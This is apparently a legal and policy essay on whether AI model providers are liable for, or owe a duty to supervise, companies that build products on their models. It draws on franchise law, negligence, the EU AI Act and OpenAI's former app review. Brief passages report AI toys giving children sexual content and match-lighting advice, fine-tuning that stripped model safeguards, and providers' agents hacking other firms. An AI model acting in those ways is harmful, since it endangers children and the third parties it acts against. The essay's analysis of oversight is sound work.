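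Justice Werdegar, writing for the three dissenters, read the remark in light of an earlier firing. Another manager, Dave Knight, had been delivering non-Domino's food to schools. Lee indicated that keeping him might cost Poff his franchise, and Poff fired him a few weeks later. Werdegar argued that after this, Lee hardly needed to repeat the warning. She mostly accepted the majority's statement of the law but thought the majority had relied too much on the contract and too little on how the two sides dealt with each other in practice. She would have let a jury decide whether Domino's had the power to make Poff fire people.

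Her argument could apply to model providers, because an integrator may depend entirely on one company's API. If a provider's employee suggests that a toy maker "reconsider" one of its characters, the toy maker may take this as an order, whatever the contract says about independence. A provider that wants to give advice without taking control would have to make clear that the integrator can refuse, and accept the decision if it does.

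### What customers believe

A franchisor can also be liable because of how its outlets appear to customers. Under the rule of apparent agency, a business that presents another as its agent is liable for the other's carelessness to anyone who justifiably relied on that appearance. The customer in the sapphire case also made this argument. She had assumed that McDonald's ran the restaurant and went there because she trusted its reputation.

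McDonald's replied that she had to prove she believed the corporation itself operated this restaurant and the others she had visited. Warren called this argument "at best, disingenuous", because the company insisted on uniform signs, menus and clothing, which made it hard for anyone to tell who ran a restaurant. He drew on a case in which a man bought a van at a Texaco station and its brakes failed soon afterwards. Texaco had advertised its dealers with the slogan "Trust your car to the man who wears the star".

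Oregon's Supreme Court later limited this reasoning. In *Eads v. Borman*, summarised by Willamette University (2012), a patient disabled by spinal surgery sued the Willamette Spinal Center, where his surgeon leased an office. To win, he had to have reasonably believed that the center itself provided medical care, rather than a building for independent doctors, and the center's sign on the building was not enough.

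A small "powered by" line on a toy's box seems a weak basis for apparent agency under that rule, since it names a component and leaves the toy maker's name as the main one. Software may confuse customers more. Emerson (2022) describes customers who follow a link from one company's website to another's without realising they have left the first. An app whose chatbot looks and sounds just like the provider's own assistant could cause the same confusion. Emerson proposes that a state or the Federal Trade Commission enforce a duty to monitor what appears on a franchisor's site. Supervision hardly matters to apparent agency, so a provider that lends its logo freely and checks nothing may be more exposed than one that inspects all the products but keeps its name off them.

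### Supervising badly and not supervising at all

None of these rules requires a franchisor to supervise anyone. A dispute between two cleaning companies shows how little the law may require. In 1989 a Maid Brigade franchise in California bought the assets of a Mini Maid franchise that was closing, including its telephone number. The Yellow Pages still listed that number under Mini Maid, so people looking for Mini Maid could reach its competitor. Mini Maid sued the Maid Brigade franchisor. The trial court held the franchisor liable for failing to use "reasonable diligence" to prevent the infringement and awarded more than $70,000 in profits, costs and legal fees.

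The Eleventh Circuit threw out the judgment in *Mini Maid Services Company v. Maid Brigade Systems, Inc.* (1992). Judge Birch wrote that a franchisor's duty to police its own mark does not require it to stop franchisees from misusing someone else's. The franchisor would be liable if it had induced the infringement or knowingly taken part in it, and might also be liable if it had refused in bad faith to use a clear contractual power to stop it. Birch also quoted a Connecticut decision that a trademark owner is not liable in tort merely for failing to control its licensees.

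Franchise lawyers Dunham, Schumacher and Schweikert (2004) warn that a franchisor that fails to set and enforce standards may face claims from people its franchisees injure, and from franchisees who think it does too little to uphold the system. Trademark law may not support such a claim, but an injured person can argue that the franchisor owes a duty under another area of law.

A company that starts supervising can acquire a duty to do it carefully. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, covers a person who undertakes a service for someone else and should recognise that third parties need it for their protection. If he is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, he is liable if at least one of these is true:

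- his carelessness increased the risk of harm
- he had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim
- the harm occurred because the other person or the victim relied on him to do the job

Suppose a provider offers to test a toy maker's child-safety filter. The provider's tester skips the test but reports that the filter works, so the toy maker cancels its own test, and a child gets hurt. The provider could be liable even though it had no say in how the toy maker ran its business. The provider would not be liable under this rule if its tester did a competent job and missed a rare fault, or if the toy only frightened the child.

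### The joint-employer rule in late 2026

Under employment law, a franchisor that controls its franchisees' staff may become a joint employer, which shares legal responsibility for workers with the business that hired them. The federal standard for joint employment has changed four times in the last decade, according to the International Franchise Association's *IFA Applauds Committee Passage of American Franchise Act* (2026).

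For union and collective-bargaining matters, the National Labor Relations Board applies a 2020 rule that treats a company as a joint employer only if it has substantial, direct and immediate control over another company's employees. The board adopted a broader rule in 2023, under which indirect control or an unused right to control would have been enough, according to McDermott's *Department of Labor proposes new joint-employer standard*. A federal court in Texas vacated the 2023 rule before it took effect, and the board formally withdrew it in February 2026, according to IFEBP's *NLRB Issues Final Rule Withdrawing 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026).

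For wage and hour law, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed a new test in April. It asks who hires and fires the worker, who supervises the work, who sets the pay and who keeps the employment records. Control that a company has actually exercised counts for more than control it has merely reserved. The proposal would exclude from the analysis the fact that a company is a franchisor, its quality-control standards, and certain agreements about health, safety or legal compliance. Comments closed on June 22, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. (Its *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a final rule from November, addresses whether a worker is an employee at all.)

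Congress may settle the matter for franchises. The House passed the American Franchise Act by 231 votes to 187 on December 2 (Henderson, *American Franchise Act Passes House*, 2026), but the bill still needs the Senate's approval. Under the bill, a franchisor would be a joint employer only if it directly controls matters such as wages, hiring and discipline. Foley's *The American Franchise Act* notes that isolated involvement would not be enough, and that a franchisor could enforce brand standards, offer training materials and set minimum qualifications for safety reasons without becoming a joint employer. Senators introduced their own version in December 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Senate Joint Employer Bill Offers Franchisors Safe Harbor* (2025) described as a protection for franchisors.

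These rules decide who answers to workers. They would not decide who pays a customer who finds a sapphire in her burger.

### Three imagined providers

Suppose a talking teddy bear explains to a child how to light a match, and the child burns himself. Any of three providers could have supplied the bear's model through an API. The "publisher" posts safety standards for toys but doesn't check whether products meet them. The "reviewer" requires every company that builds on its model to submit safety test results, and reads them before the product launches. The "approver" must agree to every change in the system prompt before it goes live.

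| Ground for liability | Publisher | Reviewer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the specific aspect that caused harm (Wisconsin) | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible if the prompt was the cause |
| Control of daily methods (Oregon) | Unlikely, unless its standards dictate methods | Possible | Likely to reach a jury |
| General control over staff (California) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
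| Apparent agency | Depends on branding | Depends on branding | Depends on branding |
| Careless performance of a safety task | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible |

In Wisconsin, the reviewer's position would be much like that of Arby's, which could also test products and end the licence. The approver has more control, because the toy maker cannot change the prompt without its consent. The approver could argue that a veto is not daily management, since the toy maker still writes the prompt. But the approver takes part in every decision about the prompt, whereas Arby's had no say in individual staffing decisions. If something other than the prompt caused the harm, such as a broken filter in the toy maker's software, the approver would have the same defence as Arby's.

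In Oregon, much would depend on the reviewer's test requirements. A reviewer that asks for evidence that the bear refuses to discuss fire has set a standard, but one that requires particular filters, wording and procedures, and then checks that the toy maker uses them, starts to resemble McDonald's.

The California test fits these providers badly, because none of them hires or disciplines the toy maker's staff. A court that adapted the test to software would probably ask who made the day-to-day decisions about the bear, and the approver would then face the greatest risk of liability. The reviewer could also be at risk if it had threatened to cut off the toy maker over a particular character, as Lee had done over Knight.

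The reviewer's liability for carelessness would depend on what it undertook to do. If it only collects test reports, it may not have undertaken to protect anybody. But it could be liable if it carelessly tells the toy maker that the bear is safe, because the toy maker may then stop testing. The approver could also be liable if it carelessly approved a prompt that removed the bear's instruction to avoid talking about fire.

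### Does the law punish supervision?

The usual complaint, that the law punishes companies that supervise and rewards those that stay ignorant, is partly true. Vicarious liability doesn't depend on fault, so the approver could carefully vet a thousand prompts and still have to pay for the toy maker's mistake, while the publisher would probably pay nothing.

Franchisors seem to write contracts with this liability in mind. Domino's agreement with Poff disclaimed any right or duty to instruct his employees about safety and security, though Domino's supplied some training material on both. The motive isn't clear from the contract, but the clause is what a lawyer worried about agency would write. Werdegar objected that relying on such language lets a franchisor opt out of an employer's duties. These cases don't show how much supervision franchisors have given up because of the law.

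The risk that supervision will make a provider liable is probably smaller than feared, because courts let franchisors supervise a lot without holding them liable for their franchisees. Arby's and Domino's both set detailed standards, had rights to inspect and could end the franchise, and both won the vicarious liability cases against them. A provider could require safety tests, inspect products and suspend dangerous ones without going much beyond what those companies did. Fear of vicarious liability is a decent reason not to approve every prompt, but it hardly justifies checking nothing.

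Liability for direct negligence partly addresses the complaint. A company is liable for its own carelessness whether or not it controls anyone else, and Sykes distinguished this from vicarious liability. Under a negligence rule, the reviewer can protect itself by reviewing well. But if it reviews badly, it may still be worse off than the publisher, unless the law also treats the publisher's failure to check as negligent. So a negligence rule removes the incentive to stay ignorant only if providers have some duty to check.

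Staying ignorant can also become less attractive once a provider knows of a specific danger. Birch relied on a 1982 Supreme Court case, *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories*, about drug makers whose customers infringed a trademark. Under *Inwood*, a manufacturer that keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing shares responsibility for the harm. By analogy, a provider that sees the bear explaining matches to children and keeps serving it should be responsible for what follows. A court would have to extend the rule from trademarks to physical injuries.

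Birch relied mainly on intent and actual knowledge. If a court did the same for AI products, a provider could protect itself from liability by agreeing to zero data retention or leaving its logs unread. A "reason to know" standard would also cover a provider that received several complaints about the bear and never opened them.

Lawmakers could remove the penalty for supervising by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it acts in a specified way. Borrowing from the joint-employer proposals, they could provide that requiring safety tests, auditing products or suspending dangerous ones does not count as evidence that a provider controls an integrator. This would help the reviewer but give the publisher no reason to start checking, just as the American Franchise Act would protect a franchisor that ignores its outlets.

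A better rule would protect only providers that actually supervise, and would leave them liable for supervising carelessly. Otherwise a provider could qualify for protection by filing test reports that nobody reads. This rule would be harder to write, because its drafters would have to define adequate supervision for products as different as toys and medical software.

### Where franchising stops being a useful comparison

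Every Arby's sells much the same food in much the same way, so the franchisor can write one manual that covers the whole restaurant. A model provider couldn't write one manual for running both a bank and a toy maker, so most providers control much less of an integrator's business than a franchisor does of an outlet's. This is a reason against holding a provider vicariously liable for every fault in the finished product, such as a loose battery in a toy bear.

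The provider's model, however, generates the sentence about the match on machines that the provider runs or rents, whereas McDonald's did not cook the burger with the sapphire in it. Read literally, the instrumentality test might make even the publisher liable, because the publisher controls the daily operation of the model that produced the harm.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, so that reading would stretch it too far. If the toy maker wrote a sensible prompt and tested the bear properly, but the model did not follow its instructions, the toy maker may have done nothing wrong. The parents would then have to sue the provider over its own conduct or, if the law allows it, over a defective product. If the toy maker had instead told the bear to answer every question a child asked, it would have been careless, and the provider's control over the prompt would be relevant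 to whether the provider was vicariously liable.

Often the model provider and the toy maker will both have contributed to the injury. The model should have refused to explain matches to a small child, and the toy maker should have noticed in testing that it didn't. The franchise cases give little guidance on dividing the blame, because the franchisors in them had not made the thing that caused the injury.

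## Whether a model provider has a duty to supervise integrators

Trademark law doesn't require a provider to check a toy bear whose maker conceals which model it uses, and franchise law doesn't require franchisors to supervise anyone. A general duty to check integrators' products would need another basis.

The argument for a duty rests on four premises: the provider can foresee the harm, it can reduce the harm without an unreasonable burden, it profits from the use, and sometimes only the provider can act. These premises hold to very different degrees for a talking toy bear, a therapy app and a general coding tool.

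A voluntary standard from the University of California, Berkeley, already contains a version of the argument. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise an organisation to take on a risk-management task if it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or if it has substantially more of these than others in the value chain. Either condition is enough, so a provider that knows enough to act isn't excused because a toy maker using its model may know much more about children.

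### Testing the premises on three products

A provider can foresee a kind of harm without knowing about the specific product. A provider that sells a conversational model to toy makers can predict that some toy will say things that are dangerous for children, as a teddy bear called Kumma did in 2025. The provider must know that its customer makes toys, and a company that opens an account online may not have said so. But asking is easy, so a provider that never asks has a poor excuse for not knowing.

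The case is even clearer for a therapy app, because its customers are in distress and some will be suicidal. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, contrast mental health advice with a humorous birthday poem. Much the same model could produce both, but a mistake in the advice matters far more.

The provider of a coding tool's model can foresee that the tool will produce bugs and that somebody will try to write malware with it, but not which program will fail or whom the failure will hurt. Such general foresight gives the provider little to look for in the integrator's product, and safeguards in the model probably do more against malware than inspecting the code editor would. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a provider also can't fully anticipate risks that depend on the integrator's tools and setting.

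American judges often explain reasonable cost with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

In a hypothetical case, a provider could spend $5,000 testing a toy and lower the chance of a $2 million injury from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.005 × $2 million, or $10,000, which is more than the test costs, so the provider should run it. If the same test on a coding tool lowered the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the expected saving would be only $200. The saving on the toy would also be smaller if the toy maker had already tested it well, because the provider would then find fewer problems.

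The burden of a precaution includes any good that it prevents. A provider could avoid the expense of checking therapy apps by banning them all, but people would then lose the decent apps that would have helped them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to other kinds of liability partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

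Profit is the weakest premise for a duty to supervise. A successful coding tool may earn the provider far more than a toy does, yet the other premises give the provider much less reason to supervise the tool. Profit does answer the complaint that supervision is an unfair expense, since the provider can include the cost in its prices. But it can also create a conflict of interest, which is a reason not to rely entirely on the provider's goodwill. Providers usually charge by the amount of text, so a provider earns more when a lonely person talks to a companion app all night.

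The fourth premise, that the provider may be the last party able to prevent harm, is the strongest when it holds. If the toy maker is bankrupt, dishonest or unresponsive, a shop can stop selling the bear, but the bears already sold will keep talking to children. A provider that runs the model through its own API can stop them the same day. The provider is less often in that position with a coding tool, because users can normally review the code before they rely on it, although this is harder with agents that run their own code. The premise fails for downloaded weights, because the provider cannot shut off the model.

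The toy and the therapy app therefore give a provider good reason to supervise their makers, while most coding tools do not.

### Objections

One objection is that the provider is too remote to have this duty. The toy maker, the shop and the parent all stand between it and the child, and each makes its own choices. On this view, the provider is like a steel mill, which nobody expects to supervise the companies that make knives from its steel.

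A steel mill has finished its work by the time someone makes a knife, but a provider that runs its own API generates the toy's sentence about matches while the child is listening. Remoteness is therefore a poor defence for a provider that serves every reply, though it is a good one if the toy maker downloaded the model's weights. A provider serving the replies may still not know that a child is hearing them, so it needs to ask what the product is.

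Integrators can also object that they know their own field. A psychiatrist who builds a crisis app has reason to resent instructions from a provider's policy team, and those instructions could do harm if, for example, they ruined the app by forbidding it to discuss suicide. Hacker and Holweg would accordingly have the provider test the base model on standard benchmarks and the company that adapts it test the result in its intended setting. They conclude that a provider generally cannot be liable for risks that come only from the setting, with narrow exceptions such as failing to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations.

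This division of responsibility works well if the integrator has the relevant expertise and runs the tests. But many therapy apps could come from small teams of programmers with no clinical training, so a provider has reason to defer to integrators who have shown their expertise. It can ask whether a psychiatrist works on the app without second-guessing the psychiatrist's judgment, and it can demand the integrator's test results without designing the tests.

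The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to supervise turns private companies into regulators. A handful of unelected providers would decide which products may exist, perhaps with no right of appeal. Providers also compete with some of their customers. A provider that sells a coding assistant could find safety problems in a rival's assistant, and the rival would struggle to prove that the motive was commercial.

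Providers already exclude customers under their usage policies, with or without a legal duty to supervise them. A duty with published standards and stated reasons could make this power less arbitrary. The duty should also be narrow, covering serious harm to people who can't easily protect themselves and leaving out matters of taste or politics. These limits would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it, because an excluded integrator would still be appealing to a company that may want its market. This conflict of interest is a stronger objection to supervising coding tools, where competition is direct and supervision prevents less harm, than to supervising AI teddy bears.

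### Informing, warning, acting and looking

People who disagree about whether providers should "police" integrators often have different duties in mind. A provider might have a duty to inform integrators about its model, warn them of a specific danger, act on misuse it knows about, or look for misuse.

A provider informs integrators if it publishes documentation stating that it has not tested its model with young children. It warns them if it discovers that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations and emails every customer that makes children's products. It acts on known misuse if a parent sends it a recording of a toy bear explaining how to use matches and it makes the toy maker fix the fault. If it then tests other companies' bears for the same fault, it is looking for problems.

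The duty to inform is very strong for all three products, including those that run on downloaded weights. Documentation takes little work, it leaves decisions with the integrator, and integrators can't get most of the information elsewhere. The main exception is detail that would help attackers. Barrett and colleagues accept that a company may keep security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

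The duty to warn is nearly as strong, because a provider that discovers a danger needs only to tell the people affected. This is easier with an API, where the provider can contact its customers directly, than with downloaded weights, where it can only publish the warning and can't be sure integrators will see it. The provider should normally warn the integrator, since it has no contact with the child or the parents. If the integrator ignores a serious warning, the case becomes one of known misuse.

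The case for acting on known misuse is strong wherever the provider can still do something about it. Once a parent has sent the recording, the objections don't have much force, because the provider is no longer guessing about a remote product and the toy maker's expertise doesn't justify the bear's advice. The provider may only need to demand a fix, rather than cut the toy maker off. The same duty applies to the coding tool if, for example, its maker openly sells it for writing ransomware.

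The duty to look is the most contested of the four, but without it a provider can evade the duty to act by leaving complaints unread. Looking costs money, may require reading private conversations, and gives the provider more power over integrators. Ramakrishnan, writing about the risks of frontier AI development, warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The same incentive applies to products.

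A modest duty to check what integrators build would remove much of that incentive. The provider would ask every integrator what it is building and for whom, read the complaints it receives, and examine products such as toys and therapy apps more closely. For a general coding tool, automated detection of serious abuse would probably be enough. There is little reason to examine every product by hand, but a provider should examine at least some, especially those that talk to children.

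### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly requires model providers to share information. Its term for foundation models is "general-purpose AI models", and it has separate rules for products companies build on them.

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give integrators up-to-date documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of product it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the technical means of integration and information on the training data. The list does not require the provider to find out what an integrator has built. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic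 risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate the models (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties require providers to look for large-scale dangers, which would not include one badly made toy bear.

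A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also test models inside larger systems with tools, and keep monitoring them after release, using sources such as user feedback and incident reports. A provider following the code might therefore learn that companion apps built on its model manipulate users. But the code focuses on the model, so a provider could comply without examining any particular app.

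Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the code gives providers a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume they had met the Act's requirements. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, contradicts this. It states that the codes do not grant such a presumption, though providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

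Article 25 comes closest to imposing a duty towards particular integrators, but it covers only "high-risk" products. If a start-up changes the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot so that it becomes high-risk, the start-up takes over the legal responsibilities for that product, and the chatbot's supplier must cooperate. Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk product to agree in writing with the product's maker on the information, technical access and help they will provide.

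A therapy app marketed as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical device, and it would be high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. The toy bear's classification is less certain. Under the 2026 amendments, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if the product uses it solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or user assistance. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the AI in a bear that explains matches is a safety component. Even if it is, the bear would be high-risk only if the toy also needed an outside safety assessment. An ordinary coding tool would not be high-risk.

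### What the 2026 amendments changed

The July regulation made the duties in Article 25 more specific. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk product, the company must, where relevant, supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The regulation also explicitly added AI models to the list of components that need a written agreement, and made breaches of either duty punishable by fines. The exemption for free and open-source components excludes general-purpose models, so the agreement requirement covers open-weight ones too. It is hard to see how a provider would make a useful agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

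The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original company has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid helping therapy apps by forbidding them, even if it expects some customers to ignore the ban. The separate duty to make a written agreement has no such exception.

The European Commission has been stricter about disclaimers in deciding which AI systems are high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. It would be sensible to read the exception to the duty to cooperate in the same way.

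The amendments strengthened Article 25's duty to help integrators but also postponed the article, along with most other rules for high-risk products. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to products that are high-risk because of their use, such as some in education, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk under product-safety law, such as medical devices.

One new rule includes a duty to act on known misuse. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, unless the company has reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to "correct observed or reported misuse". For companies that keep control of a system, such as those that run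 it through a web interface, recital 12 suggests methods for tracking and reporting misuse. The rule applies to AI systems, not to models as such, so it covers the maker of an image app more clearly than the company whose model the app uses.

| Rule | What the company must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give integrators documentation about the model | In force and enforceable |
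| Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force and enforceable |
| Article 25(2) and (4) | Help the makers of high-risk products | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make abusive sexual images | Maintain safeguards and correct misuse | In force since December 2 |

The rules for models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's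 first requests for information*.

The AI Office has since begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation concerns the companies' own agents, which hacked other firms, not an integrator's product. Constantin (2026) noted in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

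Different authorities also supervise different parts of the supply chain. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the amendments made it solely responsible for most products that a provider builds on its own model. If an independent toy maker builds the bear, national authorities supervise the bear while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. Both could easily miss a fault that comes from combining the bear and the model.

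### When an integrator becomes a model provider

An integrator that changes a model enough becomes a model provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens when the integrator modifies the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the integrator can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. Its duties as a provider cover only the modification.

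Hardly any integrator will cross the one-third threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A toy maker could weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it to sound like a bear, and still remain far below the threshold.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether an integrator's change to a model creates or increases a risk. Their test would be harder to apply, because an integrator may not know what its fine-tuning has done until it tests the model. But it would at least cover the integrators whose changes add the most risk.

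### Negligence and California's chatbot law

The United States has little regulation of how companies develop and release foundation models, so Ramakrishnan expects the common law to govern most of it for now. To win a negligence case, an injured person must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm.

A company usually owes a duty of care when its own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but it usually has no duty to control what someone else does. The outcome may therefore depend on how a court describes the provider's role. A court could find that the provider created a risk because its model gave a child instructions for lighting a match, or that the provider only failed to stop a careless toy maker, in which case it may have owed the child no duty. Both descriptions fit the bear, but the first is more convincing when the provider runs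 the model, and the second when the fault lies in the toy maker's software. A provider can also take on a duty by offering to test the toy.

The question of whether a model provider has a duty to supervise integrators is not yet settled. Courts have only recently begun to hear the first large group of injury suits about foundation models, and the suits Ramakrishnan lists are mainly about chatbots that the companies run themselves, such as Character.AI and ChatGPT. These suits give little guidance on a provider's duties when an unrelated company built the product.

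Ramakrishnan would extend negligence in two ways. He would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, which would strengthen the claim of a child whom a bear had groomed but not physically hurt. He would also let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The child's parents then wouldn't have to identify the faulty step in the model's training.

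Both changes would help people injured by the model's own behaviour, but neither would clearly oblige a provider to examine integrators' products. Ramakrishnan doubts that liability after the fact is enough. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure, in advance, that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. That approach would suit a duty to examine integrators' products, since liability alone may discourage providers from looking.

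SB 243, the companion-chatbot law California enacted in October 2025, puts its duties on the company closest to the user, the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to people in the state. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

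For a therapy app or a toy bear that builds a relationship with a child, the operator would normally be the integrator. It makes sense to hold the integrator responsible for reminders and crisis referrals, because it controls the screen or speaker and is more likely to know the user's age. The statute puts no separate duty on the model provider. If the operator is a two-person firm with no money, or is abroad and out of reach, the model provider is the only company that could still switch the bear off, and the law can do little to make it act.

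### Regulating integrators directly or through the provider

To make products safer, a government could impose duties on integrators or require providers to control what integrators do. Williams and colleagues compare these options only for companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model, so a toy maker that just writes a system prompt may fall outside their analysis.

They worry that such companies can undo a provider's safety work cheaply, and sometimes by accident. In one study they cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API so that it acted on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened models' safeguards. They also admit that verified cases of real harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

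Regulating integrators directly would let the authorities stop a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider. Well-meaning developers would also know what was required of them, and even a simple registration rule would let regulators identify them. But there are many integrators to regulate. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would hurt small firms most, some firms would ignore the rules, and a company that reaches a model only through an API may be unable to find or fix the problems it has caused.

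Regulating through the provider keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what many providers already do, such as monitoring customers and restricting fine-tuning. The provider could check customers' identities and account for likely modifications when it assesses its model. But the drawbacks are considerable. The regulator might be unable to act against a company that made a dangerous change. Providers might ban useful modifications or store chat logs for long periods to protect themselves, and the biggest providers might gain even more power. Many of the controls would not work on open models.

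Another option is to leave the matter to injury lawsuits and voluntary guidance. Lawsuits have the advantage of targeting only harm that has occurred. But victims often can't get the information they need to prove carelessness, and the law develops slowly. Small developers with few resources may never adopt the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both providers and the companies that modify their models. When governments regulate providers, they should require providers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models, and regulate the companies that modify them only if the other measures prove insufficient.

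Any such rules would cover only modifications of already regulated models. They would apply to a company that had knowingly and significantly altered a model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risk. The company would have to register, and then show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

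This is a reasonable order for the risks that most concern the authors, such as help with weapons, where the provider often understands the danger best. It suits toys and therapy apps less well, because much of their danger comes from the audience and the setting, which the integrator chooses. A toy bear can be unsafe for a four-year-old even if nobody has modified the model. For these products it makes more sense to regulate the integrator from the start and give the provider a supporting duty to look for problems and act on them. A public authority would also need the power to order the bear off the market, in case the provider is too lenient with a paying customer.

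## Approving products before they launch

A provider can look for dangerous products before or after they reach the public. Approval before launch means the integrator shows the provider a specific product and can't release it until the provider agrees. OpenAI once required this for almost every app built on its API. It dropped the requirement in 2022 and now approves only a few kinds of use in advance, which don't include toys.

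Approval requires more than an identity check, which establishes who an integrator is but not what it is making. A toy company can prove its identity and still sell a bear that gives children dangerous advice. Approval also goes further than publishing rules, which an integrator can usually accept by ticking a box. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 foundation model developers and found that the developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

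### How OpenAI's review worked

Nine months after OpenAI launched its API, tens of thousands of developers were using it and more than 300 apps ran on GPT-3, its main language model at the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*. An app counted as live and needed OpenAI's approval once it served more than five people, even if they were all the developer's colleagues, according to *Going live*, a chapter for developers published by Packt. Developers who launched without approval could lose their API key without warning, and OpenAI could block them permanently.

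To get approval, a developer had to fill in a form. OpenAI asked for a description of the app in no more than five lines, its likely users, the most text a user could enter and the most the model could return. It also asked about safeguards such as content filters, limits on use and human review. The developer had to supply a video of up to two minutes for each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI aimed to approve the app, refuse it or ask for more information within two business days.

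The reviewers were mainly interested in safety. A reply to a developer in the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* confirmed this and added that a high-level summary of the system would be enough. In another thread, *Who to contact for publishing?*, a developer who had asked OpenAI's safety team said that writers who used GPT-3 for their own work didn't need approval.

OpenAI judged each app individually but published guidelines on what it was likely to accept. An app that could only answer questions from a fixed file was "almost-always approvable", according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*. OpenAI did not allow tweet or Instagram generators, or apps that misled users into thinking a person was replying.

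The video was a weak test because the developer chose what to show. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven AI toys for a report in November 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. A two-minute video could easily have missed all this, but OpenAI would have learned from the form that the users were children, and a reviewer could then have asked for longer tests.

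### Why the review ended

OpenAI dismantled the system in stages, which the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) sets out:

- In March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements.
- In March 2022 it reorganised its guidelines into "App Review", and in June it sorted apps into categories with their own requirements.
- On October 25, 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, as long as they had submitted their app and followed the rules.
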